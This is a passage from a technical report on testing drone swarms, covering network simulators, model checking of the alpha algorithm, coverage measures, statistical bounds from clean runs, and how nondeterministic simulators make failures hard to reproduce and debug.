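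Newer tools cover other networks. *5G-NetBotSim* (2026) connects ROS to a 5G network built with the srsRAN software. *A Modular and Scalable Simulator for Connected-UAVs Communication in 5G Networks* (2025) tested scalability with three base stations, each serving seven stationary devices. *UavNetSim-v1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a lighter Python simulator for designing network protocols.

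Large numbers of drones can give the wrong impression of what a tool has tested. *Multi UAVs Preflight Planning in a Shared and Dynamic Airspace* (2026) uses UNetyEmu, which combines 3D simulation with Wi-Fi emulation, to show 100 drones over a city, but they followed preset routes and did not communicate. *Bio-inspired Integrated Networking and Control for Large-Scale Swarm* (2025) simulated up to 1,000 drones with the commercial network simulator QualNet. The drones started at random positions in a square 60 kilometres across, so even with 1,000 of them, a drone's nearest neighbour would be nearly a kilometre away on average. Drones launched from one parking lot would be much closer together and would load the radio channel very differently.

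### When realism adds failures and when it removes them

Selden and colleagues used BotNet to run the same tasks with different communications models. In one task, ten drones followed a leader. With a realistic radio model, drones that spread out too far lost contact with the leader, and the flock's average speed dropped towards zero. In some trials with larger groups, the drones never formed a stable network, so the flock never set off.

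In the other task, drones had to form a single line. Each drone fitted a line to the positions it had received and moved towards that line. When messages went missing, groups of drones sometimes formed separate lines and stopped, because each drone's own data indicated that the job was done. A failure check that relied on the drones' reports would have passed these runs.

More realistic communications models did not always produce more failures. Drones formed the line nearly as well under the model based on measured signals as they did with perfect links, but did worse under the fixed radius, which was set cautiously at 10 metres. A designer who relied on the fixed radius might have corrected failures that real radios would rarely cause.

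What a simulation finds also depends on how it measures success. With one way of scheduling transmissions, drones often failed to register their nearest neighbours. Nothing then pushed them apart, so the flock collapsed inwards. Selden and colleagues note that this would raise the flock's average speed, so a search for slow flocks would miss the collapse. They measured speed and formation errors but not collisions, and counting collisions would have exposed the problem.

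### What the models leave out

Most of these experiments cover direct links between drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* reports that Northrop Grumman's OFFSET team used a mesh in which vehicles also relayed one another's messages, because buildings blocked signals from fixed access points. Relaying creates another possible emergent failure, which a simulator without relaying cannot produce. If the drone connecting two groups flies home to change its battery, the groups lose contact even though every radio still works.

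Testers also need field measurements to set realistic rates of loss and delay. Little detailed radio data from military swarms seems to be public. The message counts from Camp Roberts are useful, but they come from one airfield in 2015, with no buildings between the drones and no jamming. BotNet's measured signals came from a Berkeley project on wireless sensor networks, so they don't capture the effects of drones banking, climbing or crossing a town at 18 metres per second.

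Adaptive jamming is a larger gap. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* gives jamming as one reason to avoid collisions without radio. A simulator can represent a steady jammer as extra noise or a higher loss rate, but an adaptive jammer would target the moments when the swarm most needed its messages. Even in Jiang's league of learning opponents, the jammers did not learn. A fuzzer could imitate an adaptive jammer by choosing which messages to drop, but the search space is very large. If 50 drones broadcast their positions ten times a second for ten minutes, they send 300,000 messages, and there are about 45 billion ways to drop just two of them.

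## How much of a large swarm's behaviour can be tested

Dropped messages are only one way a mission can vary. Suppose ten drones fly in a space 100 metres long, wide and high, and a tester divides it into 1,000 cubes with 10-metre sides. If each drone can be in any cube, the ten drones have 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible arrangements. A computer checking a billion arrangements a second would need about 32 trillion years to check them all.

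That total covers only positions. If each drone also has one of four headings, ten battery levels and five tasks, the total rises to about 10⁵³. Ten drones have 90 one-way radio links, and counting whether each one has a message in transit raises the total to about 10⁸⁰. For 250 drones, positions alone give 10⁷⁵⁰ combinations.

A swarm will never reach most of these arrangements, and most of those it does reach are harmless. But the 10⁸⁰ figure leaves out the data in the drones' memory, such as old tracks and cancelled orders, which also affects what they do next.

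### Which reductions are sound

If the ten drones are identical, swapping two of them changes nothing, so a tester needs to record only how many drones are in each cube. This reduces 10³⁰ arrangements to about 3 × 10²³. The reduction doesn't apply if the software treats drones differently, as with the rule that the lowest-numbered drone stays with a target. It also doesn't apply if some drones have older settings, like the two at Lake Eola that missed an update.

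Over open ground with no wind, only the drones' positions relative to one another matter. The tester can therefore fix one of the ten drones in place and vary the other nine, which reduces the number of arrangements from 10³⁰ to 10²⁷. This reduction doesn't apply when there is a building, a launch zone or a geofence, because moving the whole swarm 50 metres changes what it can do.

Splitting the swarm reduces the work far more. If two groups of five drones can't affect each other, the tester can check each group separately, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁵ arrangements, which the same computer would finish in 23 days. But distance alone doesn't make two groups independent. Distant groups may still share a radio channel, bid for the same tasks or return to the same launch zone. Effects can also pass along a chain of drones, as the false position did among the four drones watching a road.

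### Model checking

Model checking automatically explores every state a finite model can reach and tests a written requirement on every path. If the requirement can fail, the model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. Monterey Phoenix stops after a chosen number of loop repetitions, but a model checker can detect when a state repeats and so check behaviour that continues forever.

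In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied model checking to the alpha algorithm, a simple rule for keeping a swarm together. A robot drives forward as long as at least α others are within radio range. If the number drops below α, the robot turns around. When it regains contact, it makes a random turn so that the swarm doesn't collapse into a clump. The requirement was that no robot stay out of contact forever.

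In the model, each robot occupied a cell on a square grid whose edges wrapped around, faced one of four directions and was in one of two modes of motion. On an *n* × *n* grid, *r* robots therefore have (*n*² × 4 × 2)ʳ possible states. Two robots on a 5 × 5 grid have 40,000 states, and three have 8 million. Three robots on an 8 × 8 grid have 134 million states, or 2.8 billion if they take turns in varying order. By the same formula, ten robots on the 8 × 8 grid would have about 10²⁷ states.

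When all the robots moved at once, every two-robot case passed and every three-robot case failed. In one counterexample, two robots travel north together while the third heads south and loses contact. It turns around and follows them, but all three move at the same speed, so it never catches up. Neither a longer radio range nor raising α from 1 to 2 fixed the problem. Dixon and colleagues then reproduced failures of the same form in an ordinary simulation. Nembrini, who devised the algorithm, had already identified the underlying flaw.

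The timing assumption changed the result. When the robots moved one at a time, even a swarm of two failed. Dixon and colleagues considered these failures unrealistic, because one robot could sometimes take hundreds of steps while the other stood still. Real robots check their contacts several times per movement, so they react almost together. A model checker's answer is exact only for the model, and a person has to decide whether a counterexample could happen to real robots.

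Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, checked much larger swarms, of 100 to 500 robots, by modelling only how many robots were doing each activity. The robots searched for food, grabbed it, carried it home, returned without it or rested. There are about 4.6 million ways to divide 100 robots among these five activities, compared with 10⁷⁰ if the model tracks every robot. In one scenario, they verified that the swarm's total energy, which started at 2 million units, never fell below 1.9 million.

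Counting robots leaves out most of what causes emergent failures. The model did not include positions or collision avoidance. It also replaced each robot's random choices with average flows between activities, rounded to whole robots. If 100 robots each had a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault at each step, an average of 0.1 robots would develop a fault per step. The model would round this to zero and never simulate a fault.

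Later work on exact positions increased the size of the space more than the number of robots. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) used one robot as a fixed reference point and described the others relative to it. For three robots on a 6 × 6 grid, this cut the checking time from almost ten hours to seven minutes. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. In one set of tests, its method verified every case with one or two robots almost instantly, but had no result for any three-robot case after 60 seconds.

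| Study | What the model keeps | Size reached |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | Grid position, heading and mode of each robot | 3 robots on an 8 × 8 grid |
| Antuña and colleagues | The same, relative to one robot | 3 robots on a 16 × 16 grid |
| *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* | Continuous motion | 2 robots |
| Konur and colleagues | Number of robots in each activity | 500 robots |

### Proving a property for every larger swarm

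Parameterized verification tries to prove that a requirement holds for swarms of any size. Some systems have a cutoff, a size *c* such that either all swarms of *c* or more robots meet the requirement or none do. Checking every size up to *c* is then enough to determine whether the requirement holds for each size.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, search for a cutoff in three stages:

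1. They build an abstract model that follows a few robots individually. For all the others, it records only which states contain at least one robot. If the requirement holds in this model, it holds for every swarm size and the search ends.
2. If the requirement fails, the failure may not be real, because the abstract model can include behaviour that no actual swarm could produce. The software therefore tries larger and larger swarms until one can reproduce the relevant behaviour of the abstract model. That size is the cutoff.
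3. It checks each size up to the cutoff by ordinary model checking.

For the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, the cutoff was three robots. Finding it took about 9 minutes, and checking three robots took 15 seconds. Checking five robots directly took 197 seconds, and checking seven exceeded the time limit. Since three robots can fail, Kouvaros and Lomuscio concluded that every larger swarm can too. The proof doesn't show how often larger swarms fail. The paper gives α as 2, but the failure it describes, in which two robots remain connected only to each other, fits α = 1.

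The most restricted class of systems in *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2015) shows most clearly why a cutoff can exist. In this class, a robot acts either alone or in a step that all the robots take together. If a tester adds a robot that copies everything robot 1 does, the copy is ready for a joint step whenever robot 1 is. It therefore never holds up the others, and the larger swarm can do anything the smaller one can. Conversely, removing the extra robots from a run of the larger swarm leaves a possible run of the smaller one. The cutoff is the number of robots that the requirement mentions, so a requirement about any two robots needs checking only in a swarm of two.

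Wider classes allow more kinds of interaction, but the search for a cutoff may then fail or never end. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it for every system. Real drone swarms also have trouble meeting the conditions:

| Condition | Does a drone swarm meet it? |
|---|---|
| Drones of the same type are interchangeable | Not if they have numbered priorities or different settings |
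| Each drone and its surroundings have a finite number of states | Only if the model rounds positions, speeds and times |
| Drones interact in joint steps, or one at a time through their surroundings | Sometimes, if the model treats the radio channel as part of the surroundings |
| An extra drone can do whatever an existing drone does | Not if both need the same airspace, parking spot or transmission slot |

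The last condition rules out most of the failures that worry drone designers. Kouvaros and Lomuscio start all the robots in their model in the same square, and they acknowledge that their method can't handle collision avoidance. A 250th drone that copied the first would collide with it. Cutoffs are more promising for rules that don't depend on where the drones are, such as how identical drones store and cancel orders.

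Later research has relaxed some of the conditions. *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) allows variables with infinitely many values and demonstrates the method on trains sharing a tunnel. According to *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), Kouvaros and Lomuscio also inserted faults into the alpha algorithm to find the ratio of faulty to working robots at which it stops meeting its requirements. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the approach to agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network. It also defines an emergence threshold, a group size above which a requirement always holds.

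Those agents can sense which actions the group took, but not which agent took them or how many agents took each one. A drone needs its neighbour's position to avoid it, and a limit of two drones per target requires a count. The method also handles only requirements that cover a fixed number of time steps, so it could show that a drone reaches its goal within 50 steps, but not that it will eventually get there with no time limit.

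### What coverage measures count

Testers who can't check everything can report coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that they have tested. The figure depends heavily on which situations are in the set. Brown and Adams ran all 40 combinations of their settings at each OFFSET site, achieving 100% coverage of those combinations, but the settings didn't include ground vehicles, a commander or enemy defences.

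**Combinations of input values.** Twelve settings with four values each have 16.8 million combinations, but only 1,056 pairs of values. Each run covers 66 of those pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover them all, which is an efficient way to find failures that depend on a particular pair of values. The stale-track attack required five events together, and covering every combination of values for every group of five settings would take at least 1,024 runs. There seems to be little public evidence on how many settings a typical swarm failure depends on, so testers can't easily judge how large the groups need to be.

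**Regions of the scenario space.** Testers can divide each input into bands and count the cells they have visited, much as MAP-Elites does. Ten inputs with ten bands each make 10 billion cells, so 30,000 runs could visit at most 0.0003% of them. A visited cell can also still contain undiscovered failures. In the two-drone crossing example, the drones collided when the launch delay was within 0.28 seconds of 37 seconds. If cells were 6 seconds wide, one random run in the cell containing those delays would have less than a 10% chance of finding the collision. Samvelyan and colleagues found many weaknesses in a football program by filling such cells, but they kept the worst example in each, so much of their success came from searching for bad results.

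A tester could record the interaction pattern of each run, meaning which drones influenced which. Ten drones have about 10²⁷ possible patterns, but three identical drones have only 16, four have 218 and five have 9,608. Covering all 16 patterns for three drones is therefore realistic. Yao and colleagues provide some evidence that influence matters, since their fuzzer found far more collisions when it chose drones by an influence graph than when it chose them at random. But the graph was wrong for Olfati-Saber's program, and a coverage figure based on a wrong graph would be as misleading as the fuzzer's clean result.

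Testers can measure coverage by counting **distinct behaviours**, which means grouping runs by what the swarm did. Wei and colleagues' comparison is the most direct evidence for this measure, because their categories were types of failure. Evolutionary search found nearly twice as many types of split as random testing did, a difference that a simple count of failed runs could have hidden. The weakness is that someone has to choose the categories, and a list of ways to split apart would leave out deadlocks.

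The evidence shows that the last two measures can guide a search towards more failures, but a swarm with 90% coverage could still have more than a tenth of its failures left to find.

### What a number of clean runs establishes

Random sampling avoids the state count altogether. If a mission has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

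(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 800 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.4%. The bound is the same for 3 drones or 250, because it depends only on the number of runs. However low it is, it doesn't rule out a particular dangerous arrangement of drones.

The number of independent runs matters more than the total. If none of Brown and Adams' 800 runs at Leschi Town had contained a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate for any one combination of settings would still be 14%, because each combination was run only 20 times. If collisions depended mainly on the mission plan, the sample would be smaller still, because the 800 runs used only ten plans. Ten plans without a collision would allow a failure rate of up to 26% among plans of that kind.

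The bound also applies only to the distribution of scenarios that the testers sampled. If 5% of real missions happen in winds or radio conditions that the simulator never produced, the runs give no information about those missions. In the worst case they would all fail, so the bound for real missions would be about 5.4% instead of 0.4%.

To show with 95% confidence that failures happen in fewer than one mission in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 runs without a failure. At two minutes each, those runs would take 417 days on one computer, and a change to the software may make the results obsolete. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed, but it gives them unequal weights, so the 3/*n* bound used above no longer applies.

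Statistical model checking combines sampling with precisely written requirements. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt's *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* applies both this method and exhaustive checking to a swarm of flying vehicles searching for a target. Sampling can handle larger models, but it gives estimates.

Testers who have already found some failures can use the Good–Turing formula to estimate the chance that the next run will show a new type. They divide the number of failure types that appeared exactly once by the number of runs. If 1,000 random runs showed six types of failure, two of them only once, the chance is about 0.2%. Like the 3/*n* bound, the formula works only for independent random runs, so testers can't apply it to a fuzzer's results.

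### Do small swarms predict large ones?

Some failures need a minimum number of drones. The alpha algorithm passed with two robots and failed with three. The rule of giving way to the right can jam a crossing only when at least four drones arrive, and the emergent ACAS X failure needed three aircraft. Testers can find such failures in small swarms if they try every size up to about five and arrange the encounters deliberately.

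Leaving the encounters to chance works much less well. Suppose drones are placed at random in a square 1 kilometre across, all at the same height. The table gives the average number of pairs and trios of drones that are all within 10 metres of one another at any moment.

| Drones | Close pairs | Close trios |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.000007 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.0011 |
| 250 | 9.8 | 0.15 |

Going from 10 drones to 250 in the same area makes close pairs about 700 times as common and close trios about 21,000 times as common. A failure that needs three drones close together could therefore be common in a large swarm but almost never seen in a small one. Putting the ten drones in a square 200 metres across would match the density of the 250 and make close trios 625 times as common as when the ten are spread over the full area. Small tests should usually be at least as crowded as the real mission.

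Published comparisons rarely separate the effects of the number of drones and their density. The larger swarms that Yao and colleagues tested were also more crowded. When Zhou and colleagues doubled the size of a swarm, the results shifted towards collisions between its members, and crowding may have contributed to this. To separate the two effects, testers could compare 10 drones with 100 twice, once with the same spacing and once in the same area.

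Crowding a small swarm doesn't reproduce failures that depend on the total number of drones. For example, most confirmations of an order failed once 250 drones shared a radio channel. Adding 240 dummy transmitters to a ten-drone simulation would reproduce much of that load, but not 250 drones trying to land in the same parking lot. Extending a trend from smaller swarms is also unsafe, because behaviour may change suddenly as the swarm grows. BotNet's simulated drones could form a network in groups of 50, but never in groups of more than 100.

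Larger swarms can also avoid some problems that smaller ones have. The e-pucks needed at least five working robots to make progress towards their beacon, so a test with three would have failed because it had too few robots, which wasn't a problem with ten. Dixon and colleagues argue that two or three robots are a much harder test of the alpha algorithm than a larger swarm with a higher α, although larger simulated swarms didn't always stay together either.

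A failure check that works for a small swarm may not work for a larger one. Dixon and colleagues required every robot to keep regaining contact with at least one other. With three robots, this catches any permanent split, because one robot must end up alone. But four robots can split permanently into two pairs, and the run would still pass the check because every robot has a neighbour.

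## Why the same simulated failure may not happen twice

A search may report that two drones collided in a simulated mission, but when the tester runs the mission again with the same drones, map, software and starting positions, they don't collide. Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although neither the test nor the program has changed. Flaky missions make it hard to tell whether a failure was real, what caused it, and whether a fix has worked.

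### What changes between runs

A simulator takes its random choices, such as gusts and sensor noise, from a pseudo-random generator. The generator turns a number, called the random seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. (Users of fuzzers also use "seed" for their starting case, which here is a mission.) Several things besides the random seed can also vary between runs.

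| Source of variation | What differs between runs | What would control it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded random seed | Wind, sensor noise, random message loss | Recording the seed and reusing it |
| Thread scheduling | The order in which the computer updates the drones | Using one thread, or fixing the order |
| Message order | Which reports a drone has when it decides | Sorting messages by simulated arrival time |
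| Processor load | How late a drone's command arrives | Stopping the simulated clock until the command is ready |
| Physics-engine and graphics-card arithmetic | The last digits of positions and forces | Keeping the same program, hardware and order of calculation |
| Randomized planner | The route or plan | Fixing the planner's own seed, or saving its output |

Fixing the simulator's seed controls only its random numbers, and sometimes it doesn't control which agent gets which number. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) describes this problem in BioDynaMo, a simulator for very large numbers of agents. BioDynaMo divides its work among threads, which run side by side, and each thread has its own random number generator. If the threads update the agents in a different order, the agents get different random numbers. For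 example, the next two numbers might be 0.2 and 0.9, and a drone might lose a message whenever its number is below 0.3. Whichever of two drones the computer updates first then loses a message.

The result of a calculation can also depend on the order of its steps, because computers round. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same calculation in the same order gives the same rounding error every time, so rounding alone doesn't make runs differ. Runs can differ when several processor cores, or the many cores of a graphics card, share a calculation and finish in varying order.

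Processor load has already affected swarm results, since an overloaded computer lengthened the message delays in the MADER tests.

Planners that use language models add variation that a tester may be unable to control. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested such planners on ten simulated drones, running each configuration ten times from identical starting conditions, and attributed all the variation to the language models. A tester could check this by saving one plan and flying it ten times. Saving plans is also useful because the company hosting a model may change it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) archived its models' outputs for this reason and described them as "preserved, not necessarily reproducible".

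### How 3 milliseconds can decide a collision

Suppose drones A and B are approaching a crossing at 10 metres per second. Each claims the crossing unless it has already received the other's claim. If both claim it, the drone with less battery, B, goes first. At 0 milliseconds A sends its claim, and at 50 milliseconds B decides whether to send its own.

In the first run, A's claim arrives after 48 milliseconds, so B yields and A crosses. In the second, the computer is slightly busier and the claim arrives after 51. B has already sent its own claim by then, so A has to yield. A drone covers only 3 centimetres in 3 milliseconds, but if A waits for 4 seconds, it ends up 40 metres behind its position in the first run. Drone C, which is following A, brakes too. Drone D, behind C, swerves to avoid it and hits drone E. That collision happens only in the second run, and neither D nor E exchanged a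 message with B.

Most small differences don't grow like this, because a drone 3 centimetres off its route steers back to it. Differences grow when they change a decision, such as who yields, who takes a task, or which side of an obstacle to pass. Larger swarms make more of these decisions. If each decision has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of coming out differently in a rerun, a mission with 20 decisions has a 2% chance of at least one change, and a mission with 2,000 has an 86% chance.

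### What researchers have measured

Most measurements of this variation come from road vehicles. Chance and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine (the software that handles physics and graphics in video games). They ran each of six tests 1,000 times, sending cars and pedestrians along fixed paths through a T-junction. The standard deviation of a car's position across repeated runs reached 3 centimetres when two cars passed without touching, 31 centimetres when they collided, and 59 when a car hit a pedestrian.

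Chance and colleagues accepted at most 1 centimetre of variation between runs. They met this limit only by keeping the computer's load at 75% or less and ignoring everything after a collision. Swarm testers would lose a lot by ignoring what follows a collision, because they may want to know whether the wreck brings down other drones. The variation also spread to an uninvolved second car about five seconds after the first car hit the pedestrian.

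Large deviations can be rare enough to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had about a 74% chance of seeing no large deviation.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often differences between runs of the same simulation change a test's result. They ran randomly generated driving tests ten times each in five set-ups, three using the CARLA simulator and two using BeamNG. For the requirement with the least consistent results in each set-up, the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others was 1%, 6%, 16%, 40% and 74%.

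Running each test ten times and keeping the worst result also exposed more failures. With a driving program called Pylot, this found 66 tests that broke the rule on distance from other cars, compared with 19 when each test ran once. In another set-up, the reported figures are 645 with ten runs and none with one. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Amini and colleagues' own finding that only about 6% of that set-up's tests gave varying results on the same rule.

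Some researchers discard flaky tests, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with 1% to 5% of its tests. Amini and colleagues' videos of reruns of 40 flaky tests suggest that this is a mistake, because some of the failures may have been genuine. Only one test showed something physically impossible, a street that vanished from under the car. In the rest, the car behaved erratically or the runs differed in ordinary ways.

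More recent results are similar. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and the number of safety violations changed between runs in 96 of them (43.6%). In MetaDrive, a simpler driving simulator, it changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The tests in the two simulators used different driving programs and scenarios, so the simulators may not account for the whole difference.

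Osikowicz and colleagues also report that the similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds. This figure exaggerates the difference between the runs, because the measure multiplies the similarities of every observation and every action, about 480 numbers in 12 seconds. An average similarity of 99.5% would give a product of 9%. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs differed within the first three observations, so a more consistent start-up might make CARLA much more repeatable.

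There is much less evidence about drones. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) reports that a single simulated drone sometimes took different routes around an obstacle in repeated runs, and that difficult tests could pass in one run and fail in another. Nobody seems to have measured this variation systematically for swarms. The closest evidence is SwarmFlawFinder's similarity scores, which fell as low as 0.75 between runs of an unchanged mission. CCAST's simulator may vary too, since it was built on AirSim, which also uses a game engine.

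However, swarm simulators can be fully repeatable. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* typically simulates 34 drones, and a rerun of 1,920 earlier runs reproduced every result exactly. But its simulator is light enough to run in a web browser. A detailed simulator with separate flight software for each drone has many more parts that must run in the same order each time.

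### Making runs repeatable

The most direct remedy for processor load is lockstep execution. The simulator advances the clock by one step, then waits for every drone's software to finish computing before advancing again, so a busy computer slows the run but doesn't change the result.

Lockstep slows the simulation because every step lasts until the slowest drone finishes. Suppose 50 drones each have their own processor core and normally need 2 milliseconds per step, but each needs 20 milliseconds in one step out of 100. At least one drone is slow in about 40% of steps, so the average step takes about 9 milliseconds, more than four times as long as normal. Lockstep also doesn't control what happens inside the physics engine. Chance and colleagues used a fixed time step and CARLA's synchronous mode, which makes the simulator wait for outside software, and their cars still varied between runs.

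The simulator also needs a rule for ordering messages. It can hold all messages in a queue, sort them by simulated arrival time, and break ties by the sender's number. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes a simulator that runs all the software for a group of spacecraft in one fixed order and uses a specified seed for every noise model. Running programs one after another loses the speed of parallel processing, but this simulator saves time by skipping periods when no program has anything to do.

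The same paper describes a way to check with little computation that two runs match. At the end of each run, the simulator draws one more random number. If the software used more or fewer random numbers than before, this last number will almost certainly be different. The check could miss two drones swapping numbers, but a second check would probably detect the swap by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from each run's results.

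A proposed fix for BioDynaMo gives each agent its own random number generator and delays changes so that every agent works from the same snapshot of its neighbours. The order of updates then matters much less. The fix requires extra memory and changes to the simulator itself.

When a simulator can't be made repeatable, testers can record a run and replay it. The debugger rr, which Mozilla developed to catch intermittent failures, runs all of a program's threads on one processor core so that it can control their order. This slows down programs designed to use many cores.

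Another option is to record only the messages. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the driving program Apollo. Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input, but the timing of messages changes the input. In one scenario, the car avoided a collision in 16 of 20 runs and hit another car in the other four. DeFT works out which messages the planner had each time it made a plan, then feeds them back to the planner alone. This reproduced the faulty planning behind 658 collisions and cut the time to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%.

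Replay is good for finding the faulty decision but can't show whether a fix works. If the corrected planner turns left where the old one turned right, the recorded messages are still the ones sent after the old planner turned right. The tester has to go back to the full simulation, where the other vehicles can react.

To replay a swarm, testers also need logs that preserve the order of events. Timestamps may not be enough, because two events can fall within the same millisecond and the drones' clocks may disagree. In a standard solution, each drone numbers its events and attaches the latest number to every message it sends. The receiver then raises its own counter above that number, so sending a message always has a lower number than receiving it.

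These logs are large. If 50 drones report to one another ten times a second for ten minutes, they deliver 14.7 million messages. At 20 bytes each, that is about 300 megabytes per mission, or 3 terabytes for 10,000 missions. Testers can delete the log of each mission that passes, but they have to record every mission because they don't know in advance which will fail.

### How a repeatable simulator can hide failures

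If the simulator always delivers A's claim after 48 milliseconds, B always yields and the collision between D and E never happens, however many times the run is repeated. A fixed rule for breaking ties causes the same problem. If the simulator always processes drone 1's message before drone 2's when both arrive at the same simulated moment, it will never produce a failure that needs the opposite order.

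Testers can avoid this by treating timing as one of the inputs the search can change. The simulator uses a seeded random generator to set each message delay and to order simultaneous events. Each run can then be repeated exactly, and timing still varies between runs. A fuzzer could search for the 3-millisecond change that decides which drone yields. The delays must still match the range seen in real radios and processors, or the search will miss some failures and report others that could never happen.

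### How many reruns a failure needs

The formula for the chance of *n* clean runs, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also shows how many reruns a tester needs. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure once, when its chance per run is *p*, the tester needs:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure with a 5% chance per run, this gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 runs.

| Chance of failure per run | Runs needed | Time at 2 minutes per run |
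|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 14 | 28 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4 days |

If a mission fails in 5% of runs, a tester who reruns it only ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the failure again, and might dismiss it as a glitch. The tester also doesn't know the real rate yet, and it may be very low. Suppose a timing fault causes a collision in one mission out of 1,000, whatever the wind or the starting positions. A search of 10,000 missions will find about ten collisions, but 59 reruns of any one of those missions will probably all pass. The tester should keep all ten logs, because comparing them may reveal the fault even if none of the collisions happens again.

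The tester also has to repeat counterfactual runs. If a drone stops swerving when the tester removes its neighbour, the neighbour may have caused the swerve, or the computer may just have been less busy. The tester has to compare the change in the drone's behaviour with the normal variation between unaltered runs.

Before looking for the cause of a failure, testers usually try to cut the mission down to the few events that matter. The usual method, delta debugging, removes part of the test, reruns it, and restores the part if the failure doesn't recur. If the failure occurs in only 5% of runs, a single run per check would lead to wrongly restoring an irrelevant part 95% of the time. Even with 59 runs per check, the chance of this mistake is nearly 5% for each irrelevant part, and the chance of making it at least once over 20 such parts is about 63%. Lowering that to 5% would take 117 runs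 per check.

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted the method to flaky tests and tried it on a lift control program and a wheeled robot. By default, their version runs each shortened test 30 times and checks statistically that the test fails about as often as the original and in the same way. A faster version runs each shortened test once and does the 30 runs only if the failure doesn't appear.

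Thirty runs are too few to detect rare failures reliably. A test that fails 5% of the time has a 21% chance of passing all 30. Valle and colleagues compare failure rates using Fisher's exact test, but the difference between 5 failures in 30 runs and none in 30 isn't significant at the usual 5% significance level. They therefore also look at the odds ratio, which measures how large the difference is.

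Valle and colleagues found that shortened tests often failed more reliably than the originals, because the runs had less time to diverge. A swarm tester could likewise start a test 20 seconds before a collision instead of at launch. But the simulator would have to restore each drone's position and memory, along with all the messages in transit. If it left out A's delayed claim, for example, B might never go first.

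If a mission failed in 5% of runs before a software change and then passes 59 runs in a row, the tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate has fallen, but not that it has fallen to zero. A change that only reduced the rate to 1% would still have a 55% chance of passing all 59 runs. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

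The tester also needs a good estimate of the original failure rate. One failure in 20 runs gives an estimate of 5%, but is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. If the true rate was 0.1%, the old software would have passed all 59 runs 94% of the time, so 59 clean runs would be almost no evidence that the fix worked.

A change can also hide a failure without fixing it. If a programmer adds a calculation that delays B's decision by 2 milliseconds, A's claim will arrive in time in both of the earlier runs. The collision will disappear from those runs but return when a message takes 53 milliseconds. Reusing the old random seed may not recreate the same conditions. If the new code draws one extra number from a shared generator, every later number shifts by one place, and the gust that exposed the failure may not occur. Separate generators for the wind, the radio and each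 drone's software prevent this. The tester can then run the new software with the same gusts and message delays that caused the failure, and vary the delays by a few milliseconds in each direction.
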